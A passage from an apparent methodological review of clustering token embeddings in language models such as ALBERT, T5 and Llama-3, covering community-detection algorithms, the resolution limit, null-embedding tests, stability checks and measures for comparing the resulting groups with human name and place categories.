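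The kind of group also changes with k. In ALBERT at k = 100, Khatir and Reddy found broad classes such as names of people and places, adverbs, word fragments and number symbols, plus one very large group for the rest of the vocabulary. At k = 75, that large group split into themes such as relationships, multimedia and moving creatures, and place names separated from personal names. At small k, most groups contained different forms of the same word. Someone looking for the category "animal" would find roughly that at k = 75, miss it at k = 100, and find only groups like "horse", "horses" and "horseback" at small k.

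Khatir and colleagues say in their limitations section that k does not correspond to a level of abstraction. English names are so common in ALBERT's vocabulary that they get high-level communities of their own at k = 75, while rarer names are still mixed with places from the same region. In T5, the community of places in the United States appears one level higher in the hierarchy than the community of places in France, although the two concepts are equally abstract. Canadian places form two separate communities, of 13 and 9 tokens, at the same level and inside the same parent.

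Because there is no true number of groups, a claim about a particular group, such as the years, is easier to defend. A researcher can state the settings at which that group appears and check whether it also appears at others. Reporting the whole hierarchy is another option, but it requires evidence for the branches. If a researcher reports a single level, it is best to choose k before looking at the groups, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the level at which they look most like human categories.

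### What happens when the procedure repeats

The first version of the paper makes clear that the fourth step builds a new graph for each community, using only that community's members. At k = 50, a token's neighbours are therefore the 50 closest tokens in its k = 75 community rather than in the whole vocabulary. Two tokens placed in different communities at k = 75 stay apart at every later level, even if they are each other's nearest neighbours, so later steps can't correct an early mistake.

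It also means that the graphs get smaller from row to row in the table as k changes, and modularity tends to favour smaller groups in a smaller graph. Part of the increase from 8 to 8,626 probably comes from graph size rather than k. To separate the two effects, one could run each value of k on the full vocabulary and compare the counts.

In the last two steps, k makes little difference for most groups. The average ALBERT community at k = 25 has about seven tokens. In a group that size, each token has only six possible neighbours, so all the tokens would be linked to one another. If those links had equal weight, no split would have a modularity above 0, so any further division has to come from differences in the weights. This may be why the count rises so little between k = 12 and k = 6.

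T5's single community at k = 100 is odd for another reason. A single community always has a modularity of 0, and some other division usually scores higher, even in a random graph. It would be surprising if Louvain put all 32,000 tokens together, especially as Khatir and Reddy stop its merging early. But the first version of their paper lists both Louvain and label propagation as the community-detection step, and label propagation, a simpler algorithm, is known to produce one giant group. That would be a natural explanation for the result, though Khatir and Reddy don't say which algorithm produced which count. If it is the explanation, we can infer little about T5's embeddings from the 1 in the table, and the counts at different k may not be comparable.

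### Why stop Louvain early?

Louvain produces a hierarchy, since each round of merging gives larger communities. But Khatir and Reddy allow only one or two rounds and get their levels by changing k. They argue that summing the link weights when each community is collapsed into a single node favours merging small communities, and that the sums no longer reflect how close the embeddings are.

Two large communities can indeed have a large total weight between them just because they contain many tokens, even if each link is weak. But summing these weights doesn't by itself favour merging. Blondel and colleagues explain in their 2023 review that the smaller graph is constructed so that any division of it has the same modularity as the corresponding division of the original graph. Merging two communities therefore changes Q by the same amount whether we calculate the change from the summed weights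 or from the individual tokens.

Modularity itself favours merging. Combining two communities raises Q whenever the link weight between them is greater than the product of their total weights divided by 2m. In a large graph, 2m is so large that even a very weak connection is enough to merge two small communities. Researchers call this the resolution limit.

Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) give the example of 30 groups of five nodes arranged in a ring. All the nodes within a group are linked to each other, and a single link joins each group to the next. Louvain's first round finds the 30 groups, which have a modularity of 0.876. The second round merges them into 15 pairs because this raises modularity to 0.888. The 30 groups are clearly the better description, and the researchers suggest that such intermediate results "may also be meaningful".

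Stopping early is therefore sensible, but for a different reason from the one Khatir and Reddy give. Rebuilding the graph with a new k also has an advantage, because each level uses actual distances between embeddings again. But the graph, the weights and the set of available neighbours all change at once, so it is hard to tell why a group appeared or disappeared.

### Leiden and the resolution parameter

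Louvain can also leave a community in disconnected pieces, whichever score it uses. Suppose a community contains Italian cities and women's first names, connected only by the token "Florence". If Louvain later moves "Florence" to another community, the cities and the names can stay together even though no link joins them, because the algorithm moves tokens one at a time and has no step for splitting a group.

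Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, ran Louvain on six large networks, including co-authorship and shopping data. Up to 25% of the communities were badly connected, meaning that splitting them would raise modularity, and up to 16% were completely disconnected. Running Louvain again from its own result raised the modularity but also the share of disconnected communities, which reached 16% in the co-authorship network.

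The alternative, Leiden, adds a step between moving nodes and shrinking the graph. Within each community, Leiden starts again from single nodes and merges each one only with a group it is well connected to. A poorly connected community ends up in several pieces. Leiden then shrinks each piece to its own node, so later rounds can move the pieces into different communities.

This guarantees that every community is connected. If one keeps rerunning Leiden from its previous result, it eventually reaches a division in which moving any subset of a community elsewhere would not raise the score. After one run, Leiden had a higher share of badly connected communities than Louvain, but from the second run on it had a lower share. It was also faster, by up to 20 times on the largest network. Replicating earlier work seems to be the only good reason to use Louvain for a new analysis of embeddings.

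Both algorithms can use a resolution parameter, γ (gamma), which multiplies the expected term in the modularity formula. Standard modularity has γ = 1. A higher value gives more and smaller communities, and a lower value gives fewer. In the six-token example, the split into two triangles has the highest score for every γ between about 0.29 and 2.33. Below that range, a single group of all six tokens scores highest, and above it, the highest-scoring split divides the triangles. A group that appears over a wide range of γ is more convincing than one that appears at a single value.

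Changing γ is a cleaner way to get several levels than changing k, because the graph stays the same. If two tokens separate when γ goes from 1 to 2, the cause can't be a change in their neighbours. The levels may not be perfectly nested, but the exceptions show which tokens have no settled place. Repeating the analysis with two or three values of k would still be worthwhile, because the graph depends on k.

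Modularity still depends on the size of the graph when γ is higher. Traag and colleagues describe a score without this dependence, the Constant Potts Model. For each community, it takes the link weight inside and subtracts γ times the number of pairs of members. The average weight per pair should then be at least γ inside communities and below γ between them. In the six-token example, every possible link inside a triangle exists, but only one of the nine possible links between the triangles does, so the natural split scores best for any γ between 1/9 and 1. Adding thousands of unrelated tokens to the graph wouldn't change this range. The drawback for embeddings is that the score doesn't adjust for tokens with many links, so hubs may distort the communities more than they do with modularity.

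### Label propagation

Raghavan, Albert and Kumara (2007) proposed label propagation in *Near linear time algorithm to detect community structures in large-scale networks*. Each node starts with its own label. The algorithm then visits the nodes in random order and gives each one the most common label among its neighbours, breaking ties at random. It stops when every node has a label that is at least as common among its neighbours as any other.

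The method is fast and has almost no parameters to set, but its stopping rule is weak. In the six-token example, both the natural split and a single group of all six tokens satisfy the rule. Traag and Šubelj note in *Large network community detection by fast label propagation* (2022) that the score the method implicitly maximises is highest when all nodes are in one community. The review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) cites a case from online social networks in which the method often produced one giant community and many much smaller ones.

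Label propagation can also split a group arbitrarily. Traag and Šubelj tested it on a ring of nodes, each linked only to the two beside it. The ring has no natural place to cut, but one version of the method produced clusters of about 2.7 nodes and another produced clusters of about 4.1. Numbers and years in an embedding table may form a similar chain, with 1950 close to 1949 and 1951. Traag and Šubelj consider label propagation useful for a first look at a network and other methods more robust, which seems right for tokens too.

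### Methods that don't divide a neighbour graph

K-means clusters the original vectors without a graph, so the result doesn't depend on the number of neighbours or on a formula for weighting edges. It alternates between assigning each token to the nearest cluster centre and recalculating the centres. The method is simple and well understood, but it tends to favour compact clusters of similar spread, and it puts every token in a cluster. It is a good baseline for any graph method.

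Hierarchical clustering usually starts with single tokens and keeps merging the two most similar groups until only one is left. This produces a complete tree, so researchers can choose the level afterwards. Storing all the pairwise distances takes about 2 gigabytes for ALBERT's vocabulary and 33 for Llama-3's, which is manageable. The main weakness is that the method can't undo a bad merge. The tree also doesn't show which level to use, so Raghavan and colleagues note that researchers need a separate measure, such as modularity, to choose one.

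Spectral clustering uses the leading eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, which describe the graph's broadest divisions. It uses the whole graph at once and is less sensitive than Louvain to node order. According to the 2023 review by Blondel and colleagues, such methods only work for networks of around 10,000 nodes, which would exclude every vocabulary in the table. That limit seems too strict for finding a few large groups, since McInnes and colleagues use eigenvectors of the same kind of graph to start UMAP's layout on much larger datasets. Finding thousands of small groups this way would take far more computation.

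Density-based methods, such as DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, group points in crowded regions and leave the rest unassigned. This suits tokens because there is no reason to think that all 30,000 belong to meaningful categories. A partition has to assign every token, including "whereas" and "rastructure", and such tokens make the groups they join look worse. But distances in high-dimensional data are all rather similar, so crowded regions may not stand out, and the method may leave most of the vocabulary unassigned. Density-based methods should also use the original distances, because UMAP's weights are designed to remove differences in density.

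In their usual form, none of these methods lets a token belong to two groups, which is a problem for words like "Paris". Clique percolation, which Raghavan and colleagues describe, does allow this. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another. Two cliques of four nodes are adjacent if they share three nodes, and a community is a chain of adjacent cliques. "Paris" could be in one chain with "Rome" and "Madrid" and in another with first names, without merging the two. However, finding all such communities can take exponential time, and a single missing link can break a chain. Blondel and colleagues note in their review that overlapping communities are also harder to interpret and involve more parameters.

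Leiden on a fixed graph is probably the best place to start for most purposes. Researchers interested in ambiguous words should add an overlapping method, and those who suspect that most tokens belong to no category should add a density-based method.

### Is community detection better than ordinary clustering?

Khatir and Reddy prefer community detection because, they say, it suits the network-like structure of semantic representations, doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and avoids the problems of high-dimensional data by turning the data into a graph.

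Their argument for the first reason draws on theories of human memory, in which new information becomes connected to what a person already knows. This doesn't show that an embedding table is a network, because the table is a set of points and the links exist only because the researcher added them. Some community-detection methods work in the opposite direction, placing a network's nodes in a space and then running k-means on them.

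A better argument for graphs is that they can find groups with irregular shapes. If the years from 1816 to 2021 lie along a curve, the two ends may be far apart, but a chain of close neighbours connects them. A graph method can therefore keep the curve in one group, where k-means would probably split it. The near-complete group of years in ALBERT is consistent with this, although k-means might have found it too.

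The second reason is true only in a narrow sense. The researcher doesn't set the number of clusters directly but does choose k, which largely determines it. The number of merging rounds and γ also affect it. Community detection does offer flexibility within a run, since it can find 20 groups in one part of the vocabulary and 2 in another without anyone specifying those numbers.

The neighbour search runs in the original high-dimensional space, so any hubs there carry over into the graph, along with their false links. The graph keeps only the short distances and discards the long ones, which carry little information in high dimensions. That probably helps, but only if the short distances are reliable.

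These reasons justify trying community detection, but they don't show that it works better than k-means. A direct test would be to run k-means on the same cleaned ALBERT table with 133 clusters, the number Khatir and colleagues found at k = 75, and score both sets of groups against the same list of names and places. If k-means did as well, the groups would not depend on the graph method, which would make them more credible as a feature of the embeddings.

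## Testing whether the groups are stable and more than chance

Even a modularity score close to 1 is weak evidence for the structure claim, because networks without any groups can score almost as high. Khatir and colleagues report no scores for their communities.

### High scores without groups

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, show that a random graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, can have high modularity. One of their examples has 200 nodes and about 400 links. If we split the nodes into seven equal groups at random, about 8 links fall inside each group, and the modularity is close to 0. But there are so many ways to split 200 nodes that one of them typically puts about 36 links inside each group. Those groups contain 63% of the links, compared with an expected 14%, so the modularity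 is about 0.49. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, say that a score above 0.3 or 0.4 is usually a clear sign of real groups, so this graph would pass even though it has none. They add that a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of a random graph of the same size.

A neighbour graph can have much higher modularity than a random graph even when its points form no groups, because all its links are local. Suppose 30,000 points, as many as ALBERT has tokens, form an evenly spaced three-dimensional grid, with each point linked to the six beside it. If the grid is cut into 30 cubes of 1,000 points, only a tenth of the links cross between cubes, so the modularity is about 0.90 − 1/30 ≈ 0.87. A random graph with as many points and links has a modularity of about 0.48 by Guimerà and colleagues' formula. The gap shrinks in higher dimensions but doesn't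 disappear. In ten dimensions, where each point has 20 neighbours, their formulas give about 0.47 for the grid and 0.21 for a random graph. The modularity of a structureless cloud of embeddings therefore depends on how many dimensions the cloud effectively fills, so there is no universal threshold for deciding whether a score is higher than chance.

Davis and Sethuraman (2016), in *Consistency of modularity clustering on random geometric graphs*, proved a more general result for points placed at random in a region and linked according to distance. As the number of points grows, the modularity of any division into K equal pieces approaches 1 − 1/K, which would be 0.875 for 8 pieces and 0.992 for 133. Their graphs link points within a shrinking range, not to a fixed number of neighbours, and in hundreds of dimensions, getting near the limit would take far more points than any vocabulary has.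 They also showed that the best division has pieces of equal size with the shortest possible borders between them. Such pieces are compact and their members are similar to one another, although nothing separates one piece from the next.

ALBERT's embeddings of whole numbers may be an example. Khatir and colleagues found communities for 0–100, 100–262, 263–300, 300–400 and everything above 400. In the 100–262 group, 94% of the numbers were among the three nearest neighbours of both the number before and the number after. The numbers seem to form a chain that the algorithm probably had to cut somewhere. The break between 262 and 263 corresponds to no human category.

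Scores also rise with the size of the network. In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) showed that the maximum score approaches 1 as a network gains more groups, even if the groups are no more distinct. They mention a web graph of 118 million pages that scores at least 0.984, and warn that this may not mean the graph is particularly modular. Llama-3's vocabulary is four times as large as ALBERT's, so we would expect it to score higher for that reason alone.

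### The resolution limit applied to tokens

Because of the resolution limit, a high modularity score can also come from merging groups that belong apart. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that, in a network with L links, maximising modularity merges two connected groups if each has fewer than √(L/2) internal links, however dense they are.

In a graph of Llama-3's 128,256 tokens with k = 6, the neighbour lists have 769,536 entries in total. The number of links, L, ranges from 384,768 if every listing is mutual to 769,536 if none is. The threshold is therefore between about 439 and 620 internal links. Each token contributes between three and six links, so the threshold corresponds to a group of roughly 100 to 150 tokens. The seven weekdays and the twelve months are far below it, as are most groups of currencies or colours. UMAP's weights would change the figures, but not enough to bring such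 small categories above the threshold.

A second threshold applies to groups that the algorithm has already found. A group with fewer than √(2L) internal links, which here corresponds to about 200 to 290 tokens, could be a combination of smaller, almost unrelated groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy checked this on a network of 409,687 Amazon products, which has about six links per product and so resembles a k = 6 token graph. An earlier analysis had divided the network into 1,684 groups, and they estimated that over 95% of these were below the threshold. Larger groups can also be combinations, because the threshold rises when groups share many links.

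This calculation assumes that the algorithm gets close to the maximum score on the whole graph. Khatir and colleagues stop Louvain early, which can leave small groups that a full run would merge. But the size of the groups then depends on when the researcher stops the algorithm rather than on the score.

Their re-clustering inside each community also lowers the limit, because L is much smaller there. By the last step, an average Llama-3 community has about seven tokens and at most 21 links, so the limit is about three links, the number in a triangle. At this level, the main risk is that the algorithm splits real groups rather than merging them.

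Fortunato and Barthélemy tried the same kind of re-clustering on five real networks and found more groups in every one. The number of groups rose from 9 to 57 in the gene-regulation network of yeast, and from 4 to 15 in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. They call the procedure "not safe" because it ignores all links between the original groups, but they think it may give useful hints. They also checked that each smaller group still had more internal links than expected in the full network.

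That check is almost useless for tiny groups of tokens. If a group has four tokens with 12 links each in a k = 6 graph of Llama-3's vocabulary, the expected number of internal links is 48² / (4L), or about 0.0008, so a single link between any two of its tokens is enough to pass.

Each way of reducing the resolution limit has drawbacks. A higher resolution parameter finds smaller groups, but *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* (2011) argues that such methods make the communities less stable. *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection* (2014) analyses a different score, the map equation, whose limit depends on the number of links between groups instead of the number in the whole network. In practice, this makes the limit orders of magnitude smaller. The map equation would be a reasonable second method for finding small categories,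 though its groups still need the tests below.

### Many divisions with almost the same score

Even if modularity were the right score, the best division would be hard to identify, because different divisions can have nearly the same score. Good and colleagues showed that in a network with k groups of about equal size and few links between them, merging two groups lowers the score by at most 2/k². That is 0.005 for 20 groups and about 0.0001 for 133, the number of groups in ALBERT at the second level.

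There are also many such mergers. Even if the k groups form a chain, each pair of neighbouring groups can be merged or kept separate, which gives 2^(k−1) divisions. That is about half a million for 20 groups and more than 10^39 for 133. The more groups a network has, the more divisions score almost as well as the best one. This explains why quite different algorithms all reach high scores and still disagree about the groups.

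In a ring of 24 small, fully linked groups, the high-scoring divisions kept each group whole but combined the groups in different ways. If token embeddings behave similarly, "horse" and "horses" may stay together in every run while the boundaries of a broad "animals" group keep changing. Good and colleagues collected many high-scoring divisions of a bacterium's 482-node metabolic network, and almost half of the disagreement between the divisions came from the two largest groups.

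Rerunning Louvain with different seeds understates how much the divisions can vary. Simulated annealing is a slower search that explores more widely because it accepts some worsening moves. On the same metabolic network, the number of internal links per node, averaged over the groups, had a standard deviation across divisions of 0.095 with Louvain and 0.223 with annealing. A hundred Louvain runs may therefore give similar results only because they keep searching in the same places.

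### Statistical inference instead of modularity

Peixoto (2021) argues that researchers shouldn't use descriptive methods, which summarise a network, to draw conclusions about how it formed. In many cases he prefers inferential methods, because they use statistical evidence to separate structure from randomness. The standard inferential tool, the stochastic block model, assumes that each node belongs to a hidden group and that the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. Fitting the model means finding the groups that best explain the links, with a penalty for each extra group. If the links are purely random, a well-designed version should return one group.

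The distinction is useful here because the claim about structure is inferential. A researcher who only wants a convenient map of a vocabulary can use modularity without worrying about any of this. Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues had already argued in *Different approaches to community detection* (2017) that people look for communities for different reasons and should choose a method that suits their purpose.

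Good and colleagues note that the likelihood scores used by inferential methods can also have many near-equal optima. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018), which compares 16 methods, cites a theorem that no method can be best on all networks.

A more specific objection for token embeddings is that a block model tests against the wrong kind of randomness. The earlier grid, with 30,000 points and 90,000 links, is an example. Models can be compared by counting the bits needed to describe the graph, including the group labels. Dividing the grid into 30 cubes saves about 4 bits per link, or 356,000 bits, because most links are then inside a cube. The labels add about 5 bits per point, or 147,000 bits. The description with 30 groups is therefore about 200,000 bits shorter than the one without groups, even though the grid has no groups.

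The block model correctly shows that the links are not random, but this is true of every neighbour graph, because the researcher places the links by distance. Randomising the embeddings and building a new graph is therefore better than randomising the links.

### Null embeddings

A null embedding is a table of the same size as the real one but without the structure being tested. The researcher runs the same pipeline on both tables, including centring, values of k, early stopping and any re-clustering, and compares the results. Three kinds of null embedding are easy to make.

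| Null embedding | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate shuffled across tokens | The values in each coordinate, including outliers | Relations between coordinates, and with them most groups and most differences in vector length |
| Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance | The average vector, the spread in every direction and the correlations between coordinates | Separate clumps, gaps, curves and unusually long or short vectors |
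| Untrained matrix | The number of dimensions and the scale of the starting values | Everything the model learned |

The untrained matrix is the weakest comparison, because almost any trained table should beat it, even one that had learned only which tokens are common. Its values are usually independent random numbers that fill all the dimensions evenly, so its neighbour graph resembles a random graph more than a grid. The comparison is still worth running for an untied input table, which can stay close to its starting values for thousands of training steps. The model's actual starting matrix, if the developer has published it, is better than a newly drawn one.

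Shuffling has a similar weakness because it breaks the correlations, which spreads the points over more dimensions than the real embeddings occupy and lowers the modularity. One remedy is to rotate the table to its principal axes, the uncorrelated directions of greatest variation, and shuffle the coordinates along each of these axes. This preserves the covariance as well as the distribution along each axis.

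The Gaussian cloud is the most informative of the three because it occupies about as many dimensions as the real table. To make it, one computes the covariance matrix C, finds a matrix A with AAᵀ = C, and replaces each token's vector with the mean plus A times a vector of independent standard normal numbers. If the real table scores no higher than this cloud, the overall shape of the data can explain the communities. The test is somewhat conservative because real groups contribute to the covariance. For example, if names and fragments form two distant clumps, the Gaussian cloud is stretched along the line between them, and the algorithm may split the cloud in the same place.

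At least four results are worth comparing: the modularity at each k, the number and sizes of the communities, the skewness of the neighbour counts, and the agreement between repeated runs. If a Gaussian cloud also breaks into thousands of groups of three or four points at k = 6, we can't learn anything about language from the community counts at that k.

To get a p-value, one can generate many null tables and compute (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of null tables and k is the number that score at least as high as the real one. With 99 null tables, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. But a vocabulary is so large that even a trivial difference may be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more than the p-value.

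The years and first names might account for all of the difference between the real clusters and the null, so each group needs its own test. One option is to measure how much closer a group's members are to each other than to the nearest tokens outside it, and to compare that with groups of the same size from the null tables. Testing each of ALBERT's 8,626 smallest communities at the 5% level would pass about 430 by chance even if none were real, so the researcher has to use a stricter threshold or control the expected share of false discoveries.

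### Varying the settings

A group that beats the null could still depend on an arbitrary choice, so the next step is to change the settings one at a time and see which groups come back:

1. Run the algorithm with at least 20 random seeds, and add a second algorithm because Louvain explores so narrowly.
2. Change k by small amounts, such as from 25 to 20 and 30, and build each graph on the full vocabulary.
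3. Compare cosine distance with Euclidean distance on centred vectors.
4. Draw random samples of 80% of the tokens and rebuild the graph for each. Two such samples share about 64% of the vocabulary, and the comparison uses those shared tokens.

The second step requires the full vocabulary because communities made by re-clustering larger ones always fit inside them, so the procedure produces their agreement across values of k.

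AMI is a good summary of how well two runs agree overall, but it can hide differences in stability between groups. For a single group, the Jaccard index is more useful. It divides the number of tokens that two groups share by the number that appear in either. If the group of 203 years best matches a group in another run that contains 190 of them and 10 other numbers, the index is 190/213, or 0.89. Neither measure suits a comparison between very different values of k, because a small group can lie entirely inside a large one and still score badly. A better measure for that comparison is the share of token pairs together at the small k that are still together at the large k.

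Stability alone is not evidence of real groups. Davis and Sethuraman give the example of cutting a shape into two equal parts with the shortest possible border. A long, thin rectangle has only one such cut, straight across the middle, while a disc has infinitely many, one along each diameter. Points scattered evenly over the rectangle would therefore fall into nearly the same two groups in every run, although no gap separates them. Token embeddings could produce the same effect because they usually vary more along some directions than others, so the stability of the real table has to be compared with that of the Gaussian cloud, which is just as elongated.

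### Combining many runs

When runs disagree, consensus clustering combines their results. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) applies it to a network whose nodes are the weight matrices of a Llama model. Two matrices have a strong link if they matter for the same skills, such as planning or working memory. The researchers ran Louvain 100 times and recorded how often each pair of matrices landed in the same community. They then applied hierarchical clustering to these frequencies to get a final set of groups.

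The same method would work for tokens. If "Paris" and "Rome" are together in 93 of 100 runs, their entry in the table is 0.93. If "Paris" is with European cities in 55 runs and with first names in 45, the table shows an ambiguity that you couldn't see in a single run. ALBERT's vocabulary has 450 million pairs of tokens, which fit in about half a gigabyte at one byte per pair. Llama-3's would need about 8 gigabytes.

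Consensus removes only the randomness of the algorithm. It would also produce groups from a Gaussian cloud, because a hundred runs would still give a table of frequencies that hierarchical clustering could divide. The runs should therefore include different algorithms and vocabulary samples, and the null tables should go through the same consensus step.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that stable communities can fail other tests. When they trained only the matrices in the community that best matched a task, the model was not clearly more accurate than when they trained a random set of the same size. In a separate network of skills, the communities matched the standard categories of cognitive psychology about as well as expected by chance.

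### Testing groups on the data that defined them

Biologists who study single cells have faced the same problems with a nearly identical pipeline. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, link each cell to its nearest neighbours, and run Louvain or Leiden to find cell types. Many then test which genes differ between two groups. The p-values are often extremely small, but they can be meaningless because the algorithm chose the groups to be different.

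A t-test can give a highly significant difference between two clusters even when all the data come from one group. For example, if we draw 1,000 numbers from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and split them at the middle, the upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. An ordinary t-test comparing the halves gives a t-value of around 42, and anything above 2 usually counts as significant.

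Splitting the sample doesn't solve the problem. If we find the cut-off using 500 of the numbers and apply it to the other 500, the two resulting groups differ by just as much, because we still assigned those numbers to groups by their values.

One valid solution is to cluster the null data in the same way as the real data. A test designed for gene-expression data divides the points into two clusters and compares their tightness with that of clusters found the same way in many samples from a single Gaussian cloud. A version for single-cell data works down a tree of clusters and stops wherever a split is no better than in data simulated from one population. This version would suit the upper levels of a hierarchy of token communities well, but it fails near the bottom because seven tokens are far too few to estimate a covariance in over a hundred dimensions.

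Another solution is to divide the measurements instead of the cells. Single-cell data are counts of molecules, and researchers can randomly assign each molecule to one of two tables. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the random errors in the two tables are independent, so researchers can use one table to define the groups and the other to test them.

A researcher could find groups in one model and test whether the same tokens are unusually close in a second model trained from different random starting values. If both models learned from the same text, this rules out groups that arose by chance during training, but not groups that come from chance patterns in the text.

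Bhandari and colleagues' study of Llama's weight matrices seems to contain this error. They report that the communities of matrices have different distributions of skills, with every p-value below 0.05. But they had linked the matrices by shared skills, so the communities would tend to differ in skills even if the network had no real divisions.

For tokens, the equivalent mistake would be to test whether embeddings are more similar within communities than between them. They almost certainly are, because the algorithm grouped them by similarity. Comparing the groups with an independent list of names or places avoids this problem if the researcher didn't use the list to choose the settings.

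### What the token studies have checked

Khatir and colleagues call their community structure "significant", but they don't report comparing it with null embeddings or repeating the analysis with different seeds. They vary k, but only in nested levels. Nalagatla and colleagues come closer to the protocol here because they compared each group with a null of the same size.

Khatir and colleagues' best evidence for stability comes from comparing neighbour lists across models. For each token that two models share, they calculated the fraction of its k nearest neighbours that were the same in both.

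| Models compared | k = 3 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| T5-11B and T5-3B | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| T5-11B and T5-small | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ALBERT-XXL and T5-3B | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Llama3-70B and Llama3-3B | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Two random tables with 32,000 tokens would share about 0.01% of neighbours at k = 3 and 0.16% at k = 50. The neighbour lists are therefore far from random, and they stay similar across changes in size and even architecture. Agreement falls as k grows, which suggests that small, tight groups are more reliable than broad ones.

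But stable neighbours don't guarantee stable communities, because a community depends on many neighbour lists at once and on where the algorithm draws its boundaries. The whole numbers could have the same neighbours in every model, and their chain could still break at 262 in one model and at 240 in another. Matching communities across models would largely show whether they are stable, and running the same pipeline on Gaussian clouds would largely show whether they are more than chance. Both tests need only the public embedding tables.

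## Comparing the groups with human categories

Even a stable group may match no category that people recognise, as with ALBERT's group of numbers from 100 to 262. Testing whether groups match human categories requires labels from outside the model and a measure of how well the groups agree with those labels. The choice of measure matters because several common ones can be high even for groups that contain no information about the categories.

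### Measuring agreement

Precision and recall compare one group with one category. Precision is the share of the group's members that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's members that are in the group. For example, all 13 tokens in T5's larger group of Canadian places name places in Canada, so its precision for that category is 100%. But seven of the nine tokens in the other Canadian group also name places in Canada, so the larger group's recall is at most 13/20, or 65%.

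Other measures compare a complete set of groups with a complete set of categories. Mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing an item's group reduces our uncertainty about its category. Its maximum depends on the data, so researchers rescale it using M, the average of the entropies of the two divisions. (The entropy of a division is the average number of bits needed to say which part an item is in.)

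- Normalised mutual information (NMI) is I / M.
- Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is (I − E) / (M − E), where E is the average mutual information if we shuffle the items but keep the group sizes.
- The Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs of items that both divisions treat alike, by putting the two items together in both or apart in both.
- The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is (RI − R) / (1 − R), where R is the average Rand index after the same kind of shuffling.

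The plain Rand index is almost useless when there are many groups. Two random divisions into 34 equal groups agree on about 94% of pairs, because most pairs fall in different groups in both. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) notes that researchers more often use the ARI for this reason.

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, give an example with 27 items in three categories of nine. They divide the items into nine groups of three, each with items from only one category. The table scores this grouping and three others. For precision and recall, each group gets the label of its most common category.

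| Grouping of the 27 items | Precision | Recall | NMI | AMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine groups of three, none mixed | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Every item alone | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| All items in one group | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine random groups of three (average) | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

Putting each item in its own group gives perfect precision and an NMI of 0.50, even though this grouping contains no information about the categories. Random groups have a precision of 0.61, well above the 0.33 one might expect, because we chose each group's label after seeing its members. AMI and ARI are 0 in all three uninformative cases.

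These scores are also fairly low for the first grouping, which contains no mistakes but is finer than the categories. This matters for tokens because most groups at small k are sets of word forms that subdivide larger categories. An AMI of 0.5 can mean that the groups mix categories or that they split them cleanly, and also reporting precision helps show which. Jerdee and colleagues recommend dividing by the entropy of the human categories alone, which would give the first grouping an AMI of 1. They also prefer a different correction for chance, although the two corrections gave fairly similar results in their tests.

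NMI is especially risky for choosing between groupings. In *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015) generated random groupings of 100 objects, with between 2 and 10 groups each, and selected the one with the highest NMI with a reference of four categories. The selected grouping most often had 10 groups. A researcher who used NMI to choose k for a neighbour graph would probably choose too small a value, because a smaller k tends to produce more groups.

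AMI and ARI can disagree too. Another example by Romano and colleagues has three categories of 50 items. One solution reproduces one category exactly but puts six items from each of the other two in the wrong group. The other solution gets 48, 46 and 46 items right in the three categories. The first has the higher AMI (0.77 against 0.74), and the second has the higher ARI (0.81 against 0.79). Romano and colleagues recommend ARI when the categories are large and equal in size, and AMI when their sizes vary and some are small. A vocabulary has seven weekdays and hundreds of first names, so AMI is usually the better main measure for tokens.

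*The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) shows that both adjusted scores depend on which random groupings we use to define chance. The standard choice keeps the group sizes fixed. We could instead fix only the number of groups, which seems closer to how k-means works, or fix neither.

A more practical problem is that most tokens have no label. Researchers usually compute AMI on the labelled tokens alone, which can make a mixed group look pure. For example, a group of 14 Japanese surnames and 500 word fragments will appear to contain only Japanese surnames if the fragments have no labels.

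### Names and places in ALBERT

Khatir and colleagues compared ALBERT's groups with two public databases. One has 730,000 first names and 983,000 last names, with the usual gender of each name and its popularity by country. The other lists 250 countries, over 5,000 states and over 150,000 cities. The average precision of the main name and place groups was 0.81 at k = 75 and 0.76 at both k = 50 and k = 25.

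The eight largest groups include 946 male names (precision 0.85), 552 female names (0.87), and 390 names and places from West Asia (0.68). Their average precision is 0.81 when weighted by size and 0.77 when unweighted, because the larger groups tend to have higher precision. Together, the eight groups contain 3,841 tokens, or 13% of the vocabulary.

The smaller groups inside the larger ones are more specific. For groups of names, the table shows what share of members are human names and what share match the country in the label.

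| Group in ALBERT | Tokens | Any human name | Matches the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names, US/UK | 211 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| First names, Spain/Mexico | 87 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| First names, India | 39 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Last names, China | 30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Last names, Japan | 14 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Places, United States | 240 | – | 0.80 |
| Places, Germany | 80 | – | 0.41 |
| Places, France | 66 | – | 0.41 |
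| Places, Japan | 19 | – | 0.74 |

The figures for places are probably too low. The database lacks some English spellings, such as "Wurttemberg", and a place name that is split into several tokens can't match any single token.

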